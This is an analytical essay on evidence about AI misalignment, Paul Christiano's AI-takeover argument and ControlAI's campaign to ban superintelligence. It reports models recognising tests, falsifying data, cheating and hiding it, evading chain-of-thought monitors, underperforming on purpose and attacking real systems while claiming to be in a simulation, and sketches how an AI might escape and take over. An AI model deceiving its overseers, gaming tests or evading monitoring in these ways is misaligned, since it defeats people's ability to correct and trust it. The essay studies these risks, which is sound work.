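Test results are also misleading if a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which checks models for deception, trained models to avoid breaking rules covertly, and covert rule-breaking fell sharply. However, the models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this belief itself made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

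Apollo had only three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest effort, the figure was 50.6%.

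OpenAI tried to correct for this in its coding simulation by excluding every task in which either model said it suspected it was being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't seem to explain its advantage there. This correction can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may see no reason to hold back if it thinks its targets are fake. Astra often considered that AISI's September environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in one, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

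An investigation by Anthropic into its own models' breaches makes that excuse harder to accept. Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the model kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. The investigators edited the evidence the model had seen and reran it from chosen points in the record. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual results from the incident, without the history, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

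Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. In July the company had described the breaches as closer to operational failures, and it now says it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted, and it went ahead much less often once the investigators added clues that nobody had given permission. Better instructions would therefore help a good deal with Opus 4.7, but less with a model that explains away evidence that it should stop.

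### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Apollo and Anthropic both relied on chains of thought to learn what a model believed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which also accompanied Astra's release, reports that this evidence is getting worse. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its chain of thought contains. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in a test without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the internal monitors missed.

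OpenAI notes, however, that the evasion results come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade, and that it found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Misbehaviour that needs a lot of written planning should therefore still be visible. But the system card reports that Astra can do many more tasks with no written reasoning, and AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI does not know why Astra gained so much control over its chain of thought, though it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. If future models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon have much less confidence in its monitoring.

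This also weakens some of the reassuring results. OpenAI found misbehaviour in the coding simulation by having a monitor judge each model's chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less of its misbehaviour, the monitor may miss more, which could explain part of the drop from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra. OpenAI's production monitors also have access to a model's actions, which should expose obvious damage, but they are less useful against subtle sabotage, where deliberately poor work looks like an honest mistake.

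Other developers' models raise similar doubts. AISI checked whether models cheat in its hacking tests, and every model it checked tried to. Their reasoning often showed no sign of this, and asking them about it did not reliably reveal it. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and a company that can stop dangerous actions as they happen depends less on understanding the model's reasoning.

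### Repairs, and the companies' own ratings

There is good evidence that developers can reduce particular kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. That rate is still alarming, although the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Biased reasoning has also generally become less common across Anthropic's released models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a test that the company had kept separate from training.

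Anthropic also reported a study in August 2026 in which automated researchers, AI systems doing alignment research, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. Human researchers are scarce, and AI could do far more of this work as models improve. But the study started with known failures. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem. Automated researchers might eventually help with that too, but this study provides no evidence that they can. It also leaves open whether such methods would work on a superintelligence.

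Anthropic combines such evidence into a rating of the risk that misalignment in its models causes a catastrophe. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because the breaches had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, justifies the rating by arguing that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment already found would do little harm, and that severe, general and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives several grounds for the last claim, including its experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the current ones. Each ground supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them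 to reach "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the grounds are largely independent. If models often recognise tests, however, the assessments of both the earlier and the current models may be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

Anthropic did the rating itself, on products it wants to sell. This doesn't make the rating wrong, and the company deserves some credit for raising its own risk rating. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. The rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with that rating, but complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides borderline cases on "vibes" when judging whether a model has crossed the next threshold.

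## Paul Christiano's argument that present methods may not be enough

Tests of today's models can't settle how models with much greater capabilities would behave, so anyone who expects a loss of control must argue from partial evidence. Paul Christiano gave the fullest recent version of that argument in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto between 9 and 11 November 2026. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, hosted the talks. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the themes as alignment, oversight and coordination.

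Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. He then led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, which he still advises. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He spoke only for himself in the lectures.

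In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) argues that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warnings. Christiano (2026) had already explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he doesn't think the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He may be wrong about what a board member can achieve, but that doesn't affect whether his argument that present methods may not be enough is sound.

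By an AI takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. His argument runs as follows:

1. Companies are automating AI research, which could soon produce far more capable systems.
2. Their training rewards agents for high scores, and some agents learn to cheat.
3. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach agents to hide it better.
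4. Developers can't yet rely on any of the available fixes.
5. A failure like the July breach, but with much more capable agents, could therefore become irreversible.

### Will automated research speed up progress?

Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose research capacity doubles in six months, so that work then gets done twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next takes four and a half months and the one after that less than three and a half. If each needs three times as much work, the next takes nine months and progress slows. Computing power also limits progress, because twice as many researchers sharing the same machines for experiments won't get twice as much done.

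In September Christiano called the evidence on this very uncertain, but thought the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. If it is, algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years.

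Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that by November he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data in which he had low confidence. He cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems had completed under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by then. He also claimed that AI's advances in mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar month.

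However, mathematics is close to a best case. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, whereas a machine-learning researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Christiano grants that machine learning is "messier" and more limited by computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). His other recent evidence is METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) says anyone would have expected this estimate, because it matched existing trends and what laboratory staff had been saying. If so, the estimate confirms a trend but is a poor reason to become much more alarmed.

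Other critics doubt that this kind of AI can get so far. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that they are unreliable when a problem differs too much from their training data. Even if LeCun is right, Christiano's argument could still hold, because AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and requires little physical understanding. Marcus's objection is more relevant, because a research system that often chose the wrong large experiments to run would waste the computing power that limits progress. The recent results in mathematics are evidence that these systems can do original technical work, but much weaker evidence that they have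 good research judgement. METR found in October that Anthropic's staff still used the models mostly as assistants.

### Does training teach agents to cheat and hide it?

OpenAI's review found that the company had rewarded agents during training for breaking into systems, so there is good evidence that training can teach cheating. Christiano also thinks that training can give agents goals correlated with reward, and that such goals could lead them to seek power and cover their tracks. This is less certain. An agent that habitually deletes failed tests does not necessarily want high scores in general, and some of the July agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help others. But an agent without such goals can still do much of the same damage if it habitually attacks the scorer and falsifies records.

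The claim about penalties follows because developers can penalise only the cheating they detect. For example, an agent might be able to solve a hard task honestly one time in ten, and training might give 1 point for a success or an undetected cheat, 0 for an honest failure and −1 for a detected cheat. Honest work then earns 0.1 points on average. A clumsy cheat that the developer catches 60% of the time averages −0.2, so training discourages it, but a careful cheat caught only 20% of the time averages 0.6, so training favours it over honest work.

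Researchers at OpenAI observed a version of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). They penalised a coding model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but hid its intention.

Christiano claims only that this happens sometimes, which is as much as the evidence supports. Anthropic reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, so corrections can teach a model more than concealment. But a developer will detect fewer cheats whether its model has become more honest or better at hiding them.

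### Can alignment keep pace?

Christiano calls the existing fixes, including his own work, promising but partial. In October he told journalists that RLHF is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. RLHF depends on people recognising a good answer, and when they can't, they may reward one that merely looks good. He put his centre's chance of finding an alternative closer to 10% than 50%. Behavioural tests and chains of thought are also becoming less informative, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*.

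Some people at the AI labs, including Amodei, are more confident. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at several laboratories and at AISI, has a more specific reason for optimism. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records a debate in August between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has warned about superintelligence for decades. Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving works on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one version, two AI systems argue opposite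 sides before a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), so all three know the methods well, but they still disagree about the prospects.

This is the best supported of Christiano's premises. His argument requires only that developers can't rely on these methods yet, and neither Amodei's hope nor Irving's research programme contradicts that. The optimists predict that the research will succeed in time. Faster AI progress makes that less likely unless automated alignment research speeds up at least as much.

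### Would a failure become a takeover?

Christiano thinks the July breach followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents ended up controlling the systems used to evaluate them, but they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover.

El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes how he thinks the AI systems of 2028 might go further. A system that is covering up its cheating has a reason to prevent people from interfering, so it would prefer them to be distracted or to rely on tools it has already tampered with. It might take control of a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, gaining power at each step.

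This is the most speculative part of the argument. thezvi suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could snowball, and lists several ways it might end better: the system could stop seeking more control once it had its reward, it could forgo a takeover as too risky, or people could notice before the damage was irreversible. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman tells Shapira that he expects security failures short of extinction to give people plenty of opportunities to learn and to stop dangerous development.

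Korman's argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, people can learn from one failure before they face a worse one. But if ten years of progress happen in one year, the next serious failure could involve systems far more capable than those that caused the last one. The July breach partly supports both sides. OpenAI missed or mishandled several warnings, but the companies regained control, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards.

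The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this whole account. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to adapt. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people will let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, where a badly misaligned system would fail.

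The breach is a problem for this view because the agents seized access that nobody had granted them. Slow adoption also offers little protection in AI research, where the company that builds a model can use it at once. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger outside the laboratory. A system that controlled a company's computers would still need electricity, factories and human cooperation, and other people with their own AI systems would resist it. Christiano expects AI to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons, but no experiment has shown that these would be enough to overcome such obstacles.

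### What the stated probabilities are worth

Christiano says that he has no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of comparable past events, so any number is a subjective opinion. His widely quoted "coin flip" applies only if people develop AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower because he doesn't expect them to do so, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

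He gave a shorter-term figure on a podcast published on 16 November. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. The table compares this with his earlier estimate and with those of Hinton (*AI race needs a brake pedal*, The Korea Times, 2026) and Hubinger (*Making AI safer is not impossible*, Hindustan Times).

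| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton | End of humanity | Thirty years | 10–20% |

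Hinton and Christiano give similar percentages, but for different periods. If Hinton's estimate is spread evenly over thirty years, it comes to between 0.35% and 0.75% a year, less than a tenth of Christiano's November figure for the coming year. Part of the gap may arise because Hinton estimated the risk of extinction and Christiano the risk of a takeover, which people could survive. Hinton also may not think the risk is spread evenly.

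Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. If nearly all the year's risk comes from superintelligence, his 10% risk of takeover implies that a superintelligence would have about a 30% chance of taking over. Someone who accepts that 30% but sees only a 3% chance of superintelligence within a year would put the risk at about 1%. The near-term estimate therefore depends heavily on the pace of research. This calculation is rough, because the one-in-three figure assumes no slowdown and the 10% doesn't.

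Christiano's estimates have also changed a lot. About three years earlier, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he told Patel there was only a 15% chance that extremely powerful AI would arrive by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. His one-year estimate of the danger then more than doubled in the ten weeks to mid-November, mainly, he said, because of the mathematics results and METR's report. Revising an estimate in response to new evidence is reasonable, but one that changes this quickly can't be very precise, and he had warned in September that his numbers weren't stable.

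Those raising the alarm may also have other motives. Gizmodo, cited by Infobae, observed that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though it thought it cynical to consider only that. Hindustan Times reports that some critics see the companies' warnings as marketing for powerful products. These possible motives are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't suggest the arguments are wrong.

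The estimates are decent evidence that some well-informed people take the danger seriously, but very weak evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 2% or 30%. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for many decisions, because a government that would act on a 10% chance of losing control of the world should probably also act on a 2% chance. The error would matter a great deal if the correct figure were one in a million.

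### Is lasting control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a stronger claim than Christiano. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that no method can give people lasting control of a superintelligence.

One of his arguments is that a perfectly obedient system can't follow an order to disobey, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This paradox shows that perfect obedience is incoherent, but a useful kind of control doesn't require a system to follow contradictory orders.

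He also relies on a computer science result that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. No test can therefore certify every possible AI. But developers need to certify only the one they build, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. Engineers have proved that some small programs, such as the core of an operating system, meet their specifications, but they can't do anything comparable for a frontier model.

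Yampolskiy's other main argument is that control would have to last forever, while a single failure could be final. If the yearly chance of failure never falls below some fixed level, failure becomes almost certain in the long run. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is only about 37%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all time is less than 2%. The argument therefore works only if something prevents people from continually reducing the risk.

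To prove his claim, Yampolskiy would need to define control in a way that matters to people, and then show that every possible superintelligence would defeat every possible method of control, including methods nobody has invented. His arguments don't show this, though they are useful against anyone who promises perfect safety.

The claim that no one has shown control of superintelligence to be possible is much easier to defend than the claim that it is impossible. It concerns only what people know now, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic admit that their companies have no adequate method yet. Many pessimists also don't claim that control is impossible. Yudkowsky's claim in the debate was about human institutions, and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued in his 2022 discussion with Christiano that alignment is hard in ways people deal with badly.

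ControlAI's case needs only the weaker claim, plus reasons to think that companies might build a superintelligence before anyone can control it and that the result could be catastrophic. Christiano's argument provides such reasons, which would justify forbidding superintelligence until someone demonstrates a reliable method of control. A permanent ban would need something closer to Yampolskiy's claim, or a different objection. Stephen Casper, an incoming public policy professor at Harvard, raises one in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. He told Shapira that he supports a pause, although he is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. His main concern is that a few companies will wield extremely powerful AI, and better alignment could make that worse by giving them more reliable control of it.

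### What Christiano recommends

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later, when it matters most. On the podcast, he said he wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms for pre-training and reinforcement learning until their security is good enough to prevent theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work.

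Christiano argues that weak security now could make a slowdown impossible later. If a company built a dangerous system and stopped to make it safe, an adversary could steal the model or the methods and race ahead. He estimates that fixing the security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He also wants developers to share evidence about the risks and how well their safeguards work, and to agree on common safety standards. Governments would need to coordinate to apply the rules consistently across countries.

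Christiano admits that few people share his view on stopping algorithmic work, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. thezvi doubts that any company could protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on cloud computers around the world, though a model kept inside the company would have a better chance. This weakens the case for a pause to protect released products more than the case for one to protect unreleased systems, which worry Christiano most. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify a pause on algorithmic work, because a company can develop a better training method without building a new data centre or releasing a new model.

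## ControlAI's plan and its lobbying campaign

ControlAI has been asking governments since 2023 to stop companies from building a superintelligence, but its proposals for doing so have changed. It first proposed a worldwide limit on computing power, then licences and prohibitions on certain capabilities. It now campaigns mainly for national bans that would lead to a treaty.

### The 2023 compute cap

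Miotti wrote the earliest version, *Taking control*, for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, although the copy now online is dated September 2025. He argued that AI companies' voluntary safety policies put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a company could keep building larger systems until a test showed that one was dangerous. He wanted companies to show that a system was safe before they built it, as builders of nuclear reactors must.

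Under his proposal, a new international research body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would be the only organisation allowed to build the most powerful systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Nobody else could train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which Miotti put at around the size of ChatGPT. He also wanted a lower "danger threshold", above which a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Governments would build a "kill switch" for halting training runs or withdrawing products, and would practise using it, for example by arranging with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

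As evidence of safety, a company might show that its system could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But Miotti admitted that AI experts did not know how to prove a system safe. Until they learned, a strict regulator would have had to reject every application above the danger threshold, so the rule would have worked as a second, lower cap.

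His timetable was very optimistic. One major country would impose a cap, a second summit would consider a treaty within six months, and most major AI powers would sign it within a year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already offered a draft, which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Three years later there is still no such treaty.

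### "A Narrow Path"

ControlAI published a fuller plan in 2024. In *A Narrow Path*, it assumes that AI could cause human extinction and looks for a response that would prevent this for at least 20 years, without one country imposing its will on the others. The plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from developing AI they can't control. If they do this properly, nobody should be able to build a superintelligence for 20 years.
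- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing when states compete, or when a state or private group tries to build a system in defiance of the rules.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Researchers develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and learn to engineer powerful AI that is safe by design and stays under human control.

ControlAI hopes the last phase will help end disease and extreme poverty. The plan is therefore closer to a very long pause than to a permanent ban.

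ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments, explains how Phase 0 might work. Each country would turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator with power to withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal cases. The regulator would enforce four prohibitions, even on models too small to need a licence:

- An AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
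- Nobody may develop or use an "unbounded" AI, meaning one for which there is no robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- An AI must not be able to escape its environment, or to reach outside systems to a degree the regulator considers unsafe, even with permission.
- An AI must not improve or develop other AI systems.

Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In 2023, Miotti had wanted to ban private training altogether above a tenth of that level. Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, but approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

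Many universities and small companies could need a compute licence. A leading AI chip of 2024 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of about 100 would reach the threshold, even though such a cluster would take more than three years to train a model using 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule against AI improving AI would plainly prohibit Anthropic's use of Claude in its own AI research. Read literally, it would also stop a coding assistant from correcting a mistake in the program that trains a spam filter. The rule on escape, by contrast, could prevent too little, because a company can break it without meaning to. OpenAI thought it had sealed its test environment before the July breach. A regulator could have punished the company afterwards, but could have prevented the breach only by finding the flaw first.

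### Could the plan hold for 20 years?

In June 2025 Apart Research held an event to look for weaknesses in the plan. One participant, Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities, an inequitable licensing system and too few incentives for states to sign the treaty. The last complaint overlooks Miotti's 2023 suggestion that member states could share technical expertise with each other and deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The spam filter example suggests that the complaint about definitions is harder to answer.

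More seriously, licences based on computing power don't stop people from finding better algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, it will fall by a factor of about a million in 20 years. What takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would then take about 10¹⁹, which a single leading chip of 2024 could in theory do in under three hours. The true rate is uncertain, and a cap might slow it by depriving researchers of computing power for experiments. Even so, a regulator would probably have to lower its thresholds repeatedly, bringing more small organisations under the rules each time.

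ControlAI has partial replies. Miotti expected MAGIC to update its thresholds as algorithms improved, and the four prohibitions apply to models of any size. In an article for Persuasion in June 2026, he accepted that within a few years building a superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor the work, and argued that governments must act before then. This is a good reason to act early, but also a reason to doubt that the controls would last 20 years unless governments restricted research on algorithms too. ControlAI acknowledges that nobody has a full solution, and says it published the plan because it had found no other that tried to address the whole problem.

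### The present demand, and AI that should continue

ControlAI now puts the ban first. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on a verifiable international ban. ControlAI expects national laws to come before a treaty because they would build the necessary consensus and pressure. In September 2026, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the companies' calls for "pacing" would do nothing about the threat of extinction, but that AI development for defence and economic competitiveness should continue.

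This distinction matters a great deal to the campaign because few politicians would support a ban on AI in general. It is easy to apply at the extremes. A program that finds tumours in medical scans, for example, can't plan a cyberattack, however much it improves. The distinction is harder to apply to general-purpose models that companies adapt for specialised work. If a drug company uses a frontier model to design its experiments, the tool may look narrow, but the underlying model can also write software and search for security flaws. Lawmakers would have to either ban the model, and the tool with it, or allow the model with all its other capabilities.

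ControlAI has tried several ways of defining which AI systems to restrict, and each has flaws. A limit on computing power could forbid a very large model that only predicts the shapes of proteins, yet allow a small but efficient general one. A limit at human intelligence requires a way to measure intelligence across all tasks, and today's models are far better than people at some and worse at others. ControlAI's British bill instead covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the relevant authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). This clearly excludes the tumour detector, but a regulator has to decide whether to stop a project before anyone knows what the finished system can do.

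A law can therefore exempt most narrow tools, but to prevent superintelligence it has to restrict some general-purpose systems and research well before anyone reaches that level. ControlAI's licences and prohibitions would do this. When ControlAI says it wants to prohibit only superintelligence, it understates how much ordinary frontier development its policies would affect.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

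ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the campaign as two steps. ControlAI designs policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then tries to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process and persuade them to take a public position. In Britain, its staff began by emailing parliamentarians they had never met. Staff brief those who agree to meet, ask them to sign a statement, and later ask them to speak publicly and act in Parliament. ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to their representatives and encourages other groups to copy the method.

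Andrea Miotti (2026) explains the reasoning in a progress report. Most legislators have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and countries won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent it until their leaders understand it. Once the leaders of enough countries understand it, those countries can pass bans and form a coalition that treats superintelligence as seriously as nuclear weapons. Support in one country should also make it easier to win support in the next. When ControlAI began approaching legislators in Canada, Germany and the United States, it could already point to dozens of British supporters.

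Little public information exists about who funds the campaign. The most detailed account is Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), which reproduces a social media post quoting Wired as saying that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, supports ControlAI. According to the post, Tallinn is the only publicly named funder, led an early investment round in Anthropic, and sits on its board as an observer. Townhall is a conservative site that opposes the American ban, and its account is third-hand, so it is weak evidence that there are no other named funders.

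Tallinn's connection with Anthropic gives him no obvious financial motive to support a ban, which would probably reduce the company's value. The proposal for licensing gives more reason for suspicion, because expensive rules can protect established companies from new competitors. Townhall also complains that the sponsors of the American bill did not initially disclose ControlAI's part in it. ControlAI told TIME that it had written the British bill and consulted on the American one. Campaign groups often draft legislation, but voters have a fair interest in knowing when they do.

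ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in the period its progress report covers. It has since published a plan for spending $50 million a year.

### What ControlAI reports

The figures below come from ControlAI, some of them through other publications. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported the total for December 2025.

| Date | Reported result |
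|---|---|
| Early 2025 | More than 20 UK supporters in under three months, over a third of the lawmakers briefed |
| December 2025 | More than 100 UK supporters |
| January 2026 | Two debates in the House of Lords |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries, plus more than 90 US congressional offices |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 UK supporters, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures |
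| June 2026 | More than 150 supporters across Britain and Canada |

By May, about 48.5% of the British politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support it had signed. This is a high rate, though politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

ControlAI's campaigns elsewhere are at an earlier stage. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, and Miotti testified at them. ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate an international prohibition, and one MP signed it on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices with little more than one full-time post. It says it has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to their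 elected officials. In Germany, it had one staff member in March.

ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check the signatures, but the numbers of private briefings have to be taken on trust.

### How the campaign compares with others

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the British campaign with eight others. lgonza and a co-author published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. Their assessment is not independent, because both writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose these ties. Their data on the campaign also came from ControlAI.

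They found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each full-time member of its lobbying staff. Only two of the other campaigns matched its speed: the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to Britain's Climate Change Act. Both had more resources and existing public or political support. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, no celebrity supporters and an issue that few politicians had heard of.

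However, the 94 includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Peers can usually only delay a bill that the House of Commons wants, and devolved members have no vote at Westminster. The next table counts only MPs, using lgonza's figures. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were MPs.

| Campaign | MPs recruited | Time taken | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
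| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

On this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. This is still a good result for about three lobbyists with an unfamiliar cause, but it doesn't support the claim that the campaign is among the fastest in recent British history.

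### Does a signature predict a vote or a law?

ControlAI's British *Campaign Statement* praises specialised AI for contributing to science and medicine, and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but doesn't mention a ban. lgonza and the co-author rate this as a demanding request, but a Labour MP who signed it was asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised.

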